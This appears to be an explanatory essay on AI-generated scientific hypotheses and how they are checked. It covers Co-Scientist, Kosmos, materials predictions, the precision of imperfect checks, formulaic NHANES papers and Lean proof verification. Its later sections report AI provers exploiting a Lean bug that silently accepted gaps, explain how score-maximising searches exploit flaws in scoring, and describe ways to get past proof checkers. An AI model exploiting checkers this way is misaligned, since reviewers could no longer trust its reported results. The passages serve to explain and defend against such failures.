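Co-Scientist's best-known success was a more complicated hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade finding the answer and had not yet published it. The DNA, packed in its own protein shell, picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. Co-Scientist produced five explanations in two days and ranked this one first. However, its input included the team's 2023 paper on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses infecting the same cell, so the remaining step was shorter than a decade of work suggests. Penadés could recognise the right answer at once only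 because his team had already done the experiments.

### Hypotheses from existing data

Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, needs no new experiments. Given a dataset and a research goal, it spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing the data and reading papers. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. They estimate that this equals about four months of expert work, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each of 166 data analyses. This estimate measures effort and counts irrelevant papers the same as important ones.

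Mitchener and colleagues also asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports. The scientists confirmed 79% overall: 47 of 55 statements about data, 23 of 28 about the literature, and 11 of 19 that combined the two into an interpretation. New hypotheses appear in the interpretations, but with only 19 of them checked, the true rate for that group could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

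Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries by the AI system Kosmos as highlights, so these can't be used to estimate its success rate. Three reproduce findings that Kosmos had not accessed, and four are new. In one of the three, Kosmos reanalysed data on brain chemistry from cooled mice, and its results and explanation closely matched the original team's. Its analysis also included the claim that the brain was recycling certain molecules instead of making new ones, but the data were only a snapshot of each brain, which can't show how fast either process was running.

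Two outside researchers tested Kosmos more severely in *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025). They rebuilt its analysis of three hypotheses about radiation biology and compared each with random sets of genes. A hypothesis explains nothing if randomly chosen genes predict the outcome equally well. One hypothesis, about the gene CDO1, held up well. A 12-gene signature beat random signatures but predicted only modestly, with a concordance index of 0.613, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The third hypothesis did no better than five random genes. A check like this needs only a computer, but somebody has to choose the right comparison. Skipping that step is one reason formulaic papers from public health data are so easy to produce.

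### Materials: predicted, made and useful

AI has produced even more candidates in materials science. When Google DeepMind announced its system GNoME in November 2023, it reported 2.2 million new crystal structures and listed about 380,000 of them as stable. Researchers have to check separately whether each of these crystals is stable, whether anyone can make it, and whether it is useful. GNoME addressed only stability, by calculation.

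The calculation compares a crystal's energy with that of everything else its atoms could form. Suppose elements A and B form a known compound AB whose energy is 200 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. A proposed compound A₃B could separate into AB and leftover A. Half the atoms would then be in AB, so the mixture's energy would be 100 meV per atom below that of the pure elements. A₃B is stable only if its energy is lower than that. Materials scientists call the set of lowest possible energies the *convex hull*, and a crystal is "on the hull" if no mixture has lower energy.

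A hull is incomplete if the list of competing phases is incomplete, and the databases do not always agree. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge, a compound of titanium, platinum and germanium, two databases list it as stable, by 4 and 45 meV per atom, while a third lists it as unstable by 103 meV per atom. The usual calculation also assumes that every atom has a fixed place, but in real crystals two elements often share the same sites at random, and higher temperatures favour this. At 1,000 °C, random sharing by two elements in equal numbers can lower the free energy by up to kT ln 2, about 76 meV for each atom on a shared site. In Hf₂MoIr, molybdenum and iridium could share half of all the sites, which would lower the free energy by up to 38 meV per atom. One database lists the ordered version as stable by only 12 meV per atom.

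In 2023 the team behind the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 predicted ones in 17 days. The robots mixed and heated powders, and software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, which shows how atoms are arranged from the way they scatter X-rays. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. In their view, about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and other chemists had already reported most of the rest.

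The A-Lab team published a correction in 2026. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery (2026)*, the team upheld 36 of its 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive, so the official count is now 36 of 57 targets. But the team also explained that "new" meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, and that it had counted partly disordered versions of a target as successes. The team and its critics therefore disagree more about what counts as a new material than about the data, and the critics were right under the ordinary meaning of "new material".

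In a separate criticism of GNoME, Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined its predicted crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. The A-Lab's results don't answer this criticism, because making a powder doesn't show that it has a use.

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports a stricter test. The team chose 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly stable and tried to make each by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Six formed a predicted structure. Two formed a different structure with the right composition, 11 became disordered, 11 separated into several substances, and four gave products that the team could not identify. Of the six successes, chemists had already reported two, and a third had close relatives in the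 literature, which leaves three clearly new compounds out of 34. One of those three had a structure predicted by a different database from the one that had suggested the target.

Checking novelty was hard even for researchers who tried to be careful. Di Gianluca and colleagues used the databases' labels to screen out known compounds, and discovered only later that chemists had already reported three of their targets and had listed the composition of a fourth in 1974. One database labelled a compound "theoretical" although a standard catalogue of real crystals includes it.

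Other tests have gone much better or much worse. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and all 15 were previously unreported. Narayan and colleagues tried 15 predicted compounds containing sulphur or selenium, and none formed. Arc melting is quick and may miss compounds that a slower method would produce, so the three-in-34 result does not apply to databases as a whole. That result still makes it unsafe to count hundreds of thousands of database entries as discoveries.

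### Research ideas before and after the work

Drug and materials studies rarely show how AI ideas compare with human ones, because teams test only the ideas they like best. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford ran two experiments comparing AI and human research ideas about language models. In the first, 49 experts wrote ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated others. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories (2026)*, the system wrote 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament judged by a model. Then 79 experts scored the ideas without knowing their source and rated the AI ideas as more novel.

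The second experiment, reported in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether the ideas worked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out one idea each, with 19 ideas from experts and 24 from the AI. The researchers could adjust details such as datasets but not the main method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, again without knowing the source, scored the results from 1 to 10.

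| Measure | Experts' ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The difference becomes significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but this overstates the evidence because each project received four or five reviews. The results support the conclusion that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but they don't establish that the experts' ideas were better.

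Careless execution probably does not explain the drop. Reviewers judged both groups equally faithful to the original ideas and their code equally good, though people working on AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours against 113). The system's selection method may explain part of the drop. A ranker that picks from thousands of written proposals will favour those whose faults are not visible in the text. The scores human reviewers gave before the work were also mostly poor guides to the scores afterwards, and the AI ideas they found more exciting tended to turn out worse. A current model might well have better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now old, but reviewers would still have to judge them from written proposals.

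### The price of a test

*A Framework for Autonomous AI-Driven Drug Discovery* describes an agent that proposed three possible cancer targets in under ten minutes. Ghareeb and colleagues had Robin generate hypotheses for ten more diseases just to show that it could. Testing hypotheses costs much more than generating them, and the cost rises steeply as tests more directly address the question people care about.

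Simulations need the fewest resources. A standard quantum calculation for a small crystal takes hours of computer time or less, and machine-learning substitutes take seconds, so databases can hold millions of entries. In Si and colleagues' second study, where the experiments also ran on computers, most of the cost was people's time. They gave participants three months and paid $20 an hour, a $600 bonus and $50 for each review, or about $2,900 per idea before computing costs. The total would be higher at a researcher's normal salary.

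A cell assay is quick once the cells are ready. In Robin's assay, the cells spent one hour with the drug and three more with fluorescent beads that stood in for debris. Growing the cells and repeating the measurements takes longer, and the whole project, from conceiving Robin to submitting a paper, took two and a half months. Animal studies vary more in length. In the mouse experiment that Kosmos reanalysed, researchers collected the brains of 17 animals 30 minutes after treatment. In the standard test of whether a chemical causes cancer in rats, the animals receive it for two years.

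Clinical trials cost the most by far. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018 that the median pivotal trial, the kind regulators rely on to approve a drug, cost $19 million. That would pay for more than 6,000 projects like those in Si and colleagues' study. Macular degeneration also develops slowly, so a trial of ripasudil would have to follow patients long enough to see whether they lose less of their sight.

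### Automated laboratories and predicted results

Robots can increase the number of tests done in a week without making each test shorter. The A-Lab worked through more than three targets a day, which few chemists could do by hand. But Di Gianluca and colleagues held their best samples at 1,000 °C for a week, and that step would have taken just as long with a robot. Automation helps most when each test is short and a laboratory can run many at once.

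By late 2026 this had changed the cost of testing in only a few fields. Google DeepMind wrote in July that the gap between proposing and validating was widening in most disciplines, and that automated laboratories are expensive, suit only some fields and are at an early stage. The company has an interest in this argument because it is investing in such laboratories and wants governments to fund more of them, but other evidence supports it. *Generative design of inorganic materials (2026)*, a review from April, describes combining AI design with automated experiments at scale as an open challenge, especially where synthesis needs high temperatures or many steps. Public money is arriving, including $100 million from the US National Science Foundation towards a network of automated facilities and an £81 million centre for materials in Britain. Research on human behaviour may move faster, since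 *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes AI agents that run whole studies with human participants.

The other way to save money is to predict which tests will fail and skip them. Di Gianluca and colleagues' results show how well this can work. A separate model had estimated, from the chemical formula alone, how likely each compound was to be disordered. At least 14 of the 34 compounds had a probability above one half, and none of those formed the predicted structure. All six successes had a probability of about 0.2 or less. Skipping the compounds above one half would have saved at least 14 attempts without losing any successes. But the filter catches only one kind of failure. Nine of the 11 compounds that separated into several substances also had probabilities of 0.2 or less. A cut-off of one half is also easy to choose after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new compounds.

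A prediction of this kind is a reason to spend effort elsewhere, but it is most reliable for candidates that resemble those already tested, and new hypotheses are valuable partly because they differ from what has been tested. In an essay, Google DeepMind praises its protein-structure model, AlphaFold, for giving a confidence estimate for each part of a prediction, and says that nobody has solved the same problem for open-ended scientific reasoning. Si and colleagues propose training models to predict how research ideas will turn out, but such models would need many examples of ideas that people had tried, including bad ones. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. Those results are available only when somebody has paid for a test that failed and then published it, as Di Gianluca and colleagues did.

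## The arithmetic of many candidates and imperfect checks

A model that predicts which compounds will fail is a check, and like most checks it sometimes rejects a good candidate or accepts a bad one. How much these mistakes matter depends on what share of the candidates were good to begin with, and the calculation is the same for proofs, drugs and crystals.

### Precision

The *base rate*, p, is the share of candidates that are right before anyone checks them. A check accepts some share s of the right candidates and some share f of the wrong ones. Out of N candidates, Np are right and the check accepts Nps of those, while N(1 − p) are wrong and it accepts N(1 − p)f of those. *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are right:

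precision = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 candidates and 1% of them are right. The check accepts 90% of right candidates (s = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). It then accepts 90 of the 100 right candidates and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so its precision is 90/585, or about 15%. Precision is low even though the check accepts only one wrong candidate in 20, because wrong candidates outnumber right ones by 99 to 1.

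The formula is easier to use with odds. Before the check, the odds that a candidate is right are 1 to 99. Acceptance multiplies them by s/f, which is 18, so they become 18 to 99, a precision of about 15%. Accepting every right candidate would raise precision only to 17%, while halving f would raise it to 27%. For a proof checker, f is close to zero, so almost everything it accepts is a valid proof of the formal statement, even when very few candidates are right.

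### When a second check helps

A second check of the same quality would accept 81 of the 90 remaining right candidates and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones, which raises precision to 77%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, make this case for repeating studies. They cite a survey of 166 reported links between gene variants and common diseases that had each been studied at least three times, and only six held up consistently.

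The 77% figure assumes that the checks are independent, meaning that the second accepts only 5% of the wrong candidates that passed the first. But whatever let those candidates pass the first check may also let them pass the second. Suppose the second check still accepts 5% of all wrong candidates, but 60% of those that passed the first. Then 297 wrong candidates pass both checks, and precision is only 21%.

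AI judges often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of φ are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. That gives about 2.2 votes for these nine judges, and no more than 2.6 for a panel of any size with the same average correlation.

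All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors were independent, we would expect this to happen less than once. The human majority may be wrong on some of these questions, since Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagreed. Such disagreement would not explain a similar result on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models share more errors than inaccurate ones, so better models may not solve this problem.

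Extra judges can lower precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to competition mathematics problems. A single judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones, so s/f was less than 2. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the acceptance of right answers by 2.6% and of wrong ones by 5.2%, which lowered the ratio slightly. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote makes such answers more likely to be accepted. On graduate-level science questions, however, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. The only way to know whether another judge will help is to test it on answers whose correctness is known, which is also how researchers measure the error rates of human reviewers.

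### The argument over published research

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, applied the same formula to medicine, where the usual check is statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of seeing data at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and is unrelated to the base rate p.) So f is 0.05, and s is the study's power, its chance of detecting an effect that exists. In one example, researchers test 100,000 gene variants, of which ten affect the risk of schizophrenia, with a power of 60%. They should expect about six true findings and 5,000 false ones, a precision of 0.12%. If bias also turns a tenth of the negative results into positive ones, precision falls to 0.044%. He concluded that in most fields and for most study designs, a claimed finding is more likely to be false than true.

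Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply to Ioannidis also titled *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, agreed that false findings are more common than many people suspect but denied that he had proved they are the majority. They objected that his calculation treats all significant results alike, though a p-value of 0.001 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.049. With a base rate of 1% and a power of 50% at a threshold of 0.001, precision would be about 83%. They also objected to his bias term, which greatly weakens the evidence from even good studies. As a result, the only kinds of study he found more likely right than wrong were those he had given at least even odds at the start, which they called partly circular.

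In a reply with the same title, Ioannidis (2007) pointed out that his equations work with any threshold and that bias is real. If bias turns a share u of negative results into positive ones, even a study with no other errors can't reach a precision above 50% unless the odds before the study are greater than u. The formula was never in dispute, but the word "most" in his title depends on base rates and biases that he had to assume, and these vary between fields. *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* used published p-values to estimate the risk for trials in leading journals, and the result was close to the 15% that Ioannidis had predicted for high-quality trials. His more pessimistic figures fit exploratory searches much better, as the six survivors out of 166 suggest.

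They also disagreed about whether findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. Suppose ten teams independently check the 10,000 candidates in the first example. If each team reports everything, 15% of its acceptances are still right. But if a candidate is announced as soon as any one team accepts it, almost all the right candidates are announced, along with 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of the wrong ones, and precision falls to 2.5%. Ioannidis had calculated the precision of findings announced this way, while Goodman and Greenland were defending the precision of each team's full results. Ten AI agents that work through the same list and report only their successes would lower precision in the same way.

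### More candidates and better candidates

The number of candidates cancels out of the precision formula. Generating ten times as many candidates of the same quality produces ten times as many false acceptances, but each accepted candidate is as likely to be right as before. Easier generation lowers precision only if it lowers the base rate or raises f.

| Change to the first example | Right accepted | Wrong accepted | Precision |
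|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Ten times as many candidates | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Base rate falls to 0.1% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| f rises to 0.15 | 90 | 1,485 | 6% |
| Base rate rises to 10% and f to 0.15 | 900 | 1,350 | 40% |

The base rate can fall because people write down weaker ideas when writing takes little effort. It can also fall because a search has succeeded. A system that keeps searching the same area finds the easy results first, so correct answers that are also new become rarer. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, call this the contamination trap. When the base rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, the check's false-positive rate f has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.005 to keep precision at 15%. The check therefore has to improve as the remaining problems get harder.

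Better generators raise the base rate, but their mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The weak model tended to contradict itself, while the strong one made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. With this judge, the strong model's accepted answers are still more reliable if its odds of being right before checking are more than about 2.6 times the weak model's. These models are old, but the same explanation could also apply to newer ones.

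A language model can also filter answers that it could not have produced. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. After further training on a replacement answer, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct, which gives them a high f for outdated claims. The paper distinguishes recognising facts from checking long chains of reasoning, so its results don't show that a model can check a proof it couldn't write.

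### Retrying until a check accepts

Many AI systems try again until a check accepts their answer. Each try ends in a correct acceptance with probability ps, a false acceptance with probability (1 − p)f, or a rejection that leads to another try. More tries make an acceptance more likely but do not change the ratio of correct to false ones. The chance of getting a right answer therefore can't exceed the check's precision. With the numbers from the first example, ten tries produce a right answer 7% of the time and a wrong one 38% of the time. A hundred tries raise these figures to 15% for a right answer and 84% for a wrong one. If the check never accepted a wrong answer, a hundred tries would succeed 60% of the time, and enough further tries would make success almost certain.

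In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs. They accepted programs that passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to find out which were correct. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they had. The researchers also gave each correct program 1 point and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that the standard tests had accepted. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. The paper lists proof checkers as an exception.

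Solutions accepted after many attempts are less reliable than those accepted early, because problems vary in difficulty. The first few attempts settle the easy problems, and a smaller share of attempts at the remaining ones are correct. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-examine mathematical solutions that an automatic check had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that took two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight. Two AI judges rejected only 24% and 13% of the solutions in the last group.

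Stroebl and colleagues found that programs accepted from weaker models were wrong more often, whereas Iyengar, using partly the same data, found that false-positive rates rise with a model's ability, from 1.5% for the weakest to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that were accepted. Suppose the check accepts every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and the check accepts 1.5% of its wrong programs, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and the check accepts 31% of its wrong programs, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong.

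Even a small error rate in the check can erase much of the benefit of retrying. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a small model that made 32 attempts at each of 512 school mathematics problems. Selecting among the attempts with a perfect check gave a right answer to 77% of the problems, compared with 21% for a check with random verdicts. Reversing 10% of the perfect check's verdicts lowered its result to 53%, erasing more than two fifths of the benefit, and reversing 30% lowered it to 29%.

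### Picking the highest score

Some systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of the first one to pass. This favours candidates that exploit flaws in the scoring. Suppose right answers score up to 95 out of 100, but one candidate in a thousand is a wrong answer that scores 100 because of a flaw. A batch of ten has only about a 1% chance of containing such an answer. A batch of 10,000 will contain about ten, and one of them will almost certainly win. A large enough search will find the flaw by accident, even if the generator wasn't designed to deceive.

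The result depends on how reliable the highest scores are. Iyengar compared AI judges' votes with a score that combines many judges and scoring models. Choosing the answer with the top score was right on 86–93% of the competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the votes. On the graduate-level science questions, it was right on about 43%, which was worse than a single judge's verdict. The AI research ideas that lost their lead once people carried them out had also been selected in a similar way.

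Training a model on the answers that a check accepted can make the problem worse because, as Avestimehr and colleagues point out, each false acceptance makes similar mistakes more likely. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about training with imperfect checks, but in its coding experiments a check that accepted nearly all correct programs did not always provide a useful training signal.

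### Multiple testing and the NHANES papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects health data from about 10,000 Americans every two years. The data are free, software can download them automatically, and the latest release has more than 700 variables. If none of 700 variables were related to a disease, about 35 would still pass a significance test at 0.05.

Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills (businesses that write papers for sale) account for part of the rise. The evidence is mainly the timing, but ChatGPT, released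 at the end of 2022, can't explain that year's jump.

Twenty-eight of the papers linked depression to some factor, and none corrected for the number of hypotheses that researchers were testing on the same data. When Suchak and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, 13 of the 28 findings remained statistically significant. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and sets a limit for each. For 28 tests, the limit for the kth smallest is 0.05k/(28 × 3.93), where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/28. The 13th smallest p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059. The next two were both 0.008, just above their limits, and the rest were further above theirs.

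That result depends on the correction method and the number of tests. The more common Benjamini–Hochberg correction omits the factor of 3.93 and would have kept all 28, because all their p-values were already below 0.05. But the 28 papers are only the published successes, and nobody knows how many other factors researchers tried. If researchers had run 200 tests and the other 172 had found nothing, Benjamini–Hochberg would have kept the same 13. The 13 are therefore a reasonable estimate. Surviving the correction makes chance an unlikely explanation for an association, but a third factor, such as poverty, could still produce it.

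Authors can also retry with different subsets of the data. Of 14 papers about one measure of inflammation, ten used only some of the available survey years. There may have been good reasons for this, but an author who tries several ranges of years and publishes the one that gives a significant result is repeating the check until a result passes.

The growth extends beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) identified nine health datasets with unusual increases in papers. In 2025, 23,005 papers used these datasets, 11,577 more than earlier trends predicted. Some of the extra papers may be sound. Spick and colleagues suggest learning from genetics, where many false findings led researchers to adopt much stricter significance thresholds. The usual threshold is now 5 × 10⁻⁸, which in Ioannidis's example would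 reduce the expected number of false findings from 5,000 to 0.005.

### The queue

Checks also take time. If 100 claims arrive each week and reviewers can check 80, the backlog reaches 1,040 after a year, and a claim joining the end of the queue waits 13 weeks. After ten years the backlog is 10,400 and the wait is two and a half years. The backlog grows without limit as long as claims arrive faster than reviewers can check them. A temporary team of extra reviewers can shorten it, but it starts growing again when they leave.

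Delays become serious even before that point, because claims arrive irregularly and some take longer to check than others. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of claims waiting or under review is a/(c − a), where a is the number that arrive each week and c is the number that reviewers can check. If reviewers can check 100 claims a week, the average is 9 when 90 arrive each week and 99 when 99 arrive.

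Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, write that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals' processes. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, used language models to rewrite published NHANES studies as three new manuscripts. Each took about two hours, and none contained enough matching text to trigger a plagiarism warning. Maupin and colleagues argue that the only remaining limit on producing such papers is how fast publishers can review and accept them.

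A cheap check can reduce the number of candidates that need an expensive one, even if its precision is low. In the first example, it cuts 10,000 candidates to 585, and the expensive check then finds a right answer about once in 6.5 attempts instead of once in 100. The cheap check also rejects ten right candidates, and nobody will discover these errors without examining a sample of the rejects.

Publishers can also reject a whole category of papers. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies that rely on NHANES alone. This saves reviewers' time but also excludes sound studies. Maupin and colleagues warn that such policies may have diverted weak papers elsewhere without reducing their number.

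## Proofs checked by computer and what such a check leaves out

Proof checkers almost never accept an invalid proof, but they test only whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to check *statement fidelity*, which is whether the formal statement matches the informal claim.

### How Lean checks a proof

The idea of a proof that anyone can check mechanically is about a hundred years old. As Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements in which each entry is either an axiom or follows from two earlier ones. If the list contains A and "A implies B", B can come next. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper in this form. Published proofs leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, and writing out every step by hand would make even a simple argument very long.

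Lean makes such proofs practical because software fills in most of the steps. A complete Lean file can be as short as this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = k + k

theorem even_double (m : Nat) : IsEven (m + m) := ⟨m, rfl⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = k + k for some natural number k. The second line states the theorem that m + m is even for every natural number m, and the part after `:=` is the proof. The proof gives m as the value of k, followed by `rfl`, the rule that anything equals itself. Lean substitutes m for k in the definition, gets m + m = m + m, and accepts the proof. If the proof gave m + 1 instead, the equation would be m + m = (m + 1) + (m + 1), and Lean would reject it.

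The expression ⟨m, rfl⟩ is a *proof object*, a piece of data that records how the statement follows from the definitions and axioms. A program called the *kernel* checks it. The kernel contains only "the minimum amount of machinery" for building and checking such objects, as ammkrn puts it in *Type Checking in Lean 4*. For longer proofs, people and AI models write commands called tactics, and the elaborator, a much larger part of Lean, turns these into a proof object. The elaborator has bugs and sometimes accepts a wrong proof, but the kernel should catch the mistake.

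The kernel checks only the finished proof, so the result is the same whether a Fields medallist wrote it or a language model guessed it. A reader who distrusts the author can rerun the check. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result to reporters in September 2026, it had not yet published the proof. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already posted preprints on related problems with Lean versions that, as The Next Web noted, anyone could check by machine.

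Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a library that volunteers write and review, so authors don't have to prove basic facts again. If a new statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, many people have already examined those definitions.

### What can still go wrong

The most common danger is that the formal statement differs from the intended claim. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0 and 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. A conjecture that involves subtraction can become false, or much easier, if its translator forgets this. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that n is smaller than itself, any conclusion follows, and the proof is valid but worthless. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, mentions such inconsistent assumptions as one of the simplest ways to make a Lean proof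 look better than it is.

A bad definition can do the same damage and be harder to notice. Suppose the definition of `IsEven` allowed k to be a fraction. Every natural number n would be "even", because k could be n/2. A theorem that some complicated formula always gives an even number would look the same, but it could be proved in one line. Definitions matter especially for open problems, which often involve concepts that Mathlib lacks. Joseph Myers pointed out in December 2025 that Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of open problems in Lean, relied on more than 4,000 lines of supporting material that was not yet in Mathlib.

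Authors can also assume what they should prove. Lean lets anyone declare a new axiom or write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Both have legitimate uses. An author might take a published theorem as an axiom because formalising it would be too much work. Rute accepts this in principle but thinks that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`.

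People don't always run that command. Niels Voss, replying to Rute, listed past failures, including one involving DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. Because of a bug, an old version of Lean sometimes filled a gap with `sorry` without showing a warning, and some of the proofs in DeepSeek's paper exploited this. Running `#print axioms` would have exposed them. This could have happened without anyone intending it, because a model trained on whatever Lean accepts learns to produce gaps if a bug makes Lean accept them.

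Finally, an author can tamper with the checking itself. A Lean file can run programs while Lean processes it, and in 2023 Jannis Limperg used this to "prove" a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, without `#print axioms` flagging it. Another tool, lean4checker, sends the compiled file through the kernel again without rerunning the author's programs. This defeats tricks like Limperg's, but according to the Lean reference manual, an attacker could still get past it with a deliberately malformed compiled file. The kernel has had bugs too. Mario Carneiro found one in May 2025 while writing a second kernel, and Lean's developers fixed it. At the end of 2025, Rute considered deliberate attacks rare but expected more.

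### Challenge files and Comparator

The tool Comparator guards against most of these problems by separating the statement from the proof. Someone the reader trusts writes a *challenge file* that contains the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` where the proof should go. The author supplies a solution file. Comparator confirms that the solution proves the same theorem from the same definitions and uses only permitted axioms. The sample settings on Lean's package index permit three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets mathematicians treat equivalent objects as identical, and the third is the axiom of choice. Comparator runs the untrusted code in isolation, and the user can also have it check the proof with nanoda, a second, independently written kernel, so that a bug would go unnoticed only if it affected both kernels in the same way.

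In December 2025, Rute described Comparator as "at best, in beta" and did not know whether anyone used it, but it caught on quickly. In February, Hatfield (2026) described testing a model on 297 open problems with a home-made checker that banned 19 terms, including `sorry`. Johan Commelin replied that Comparator was the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. By September, OpenAI was publishing Comparator files with its Navier–Stokes result.

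Comparator does not check whether the challenge file itself is right. For a famous conjecture, a community can write the file once, examine it for years and use it for every claimed proof. In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow observed that an ordinary lemma in a new preprint is much harder. Nobody has written a challenge file for it in advance, so a referee has to compare the Lean version with the paper.

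### Nine lines about the zeta function

One of OpenAI's results from October 2026 shows how easy the comparison can be. The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number and returns another, and its zeros, the inputs where it equals zero, govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians proved with AI in November, is the claim that all the zeros that matter have real part 1/2. The October result, known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is weaker and rules out zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement has nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition, `riemannZeta`, so Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, see little room for rigging.

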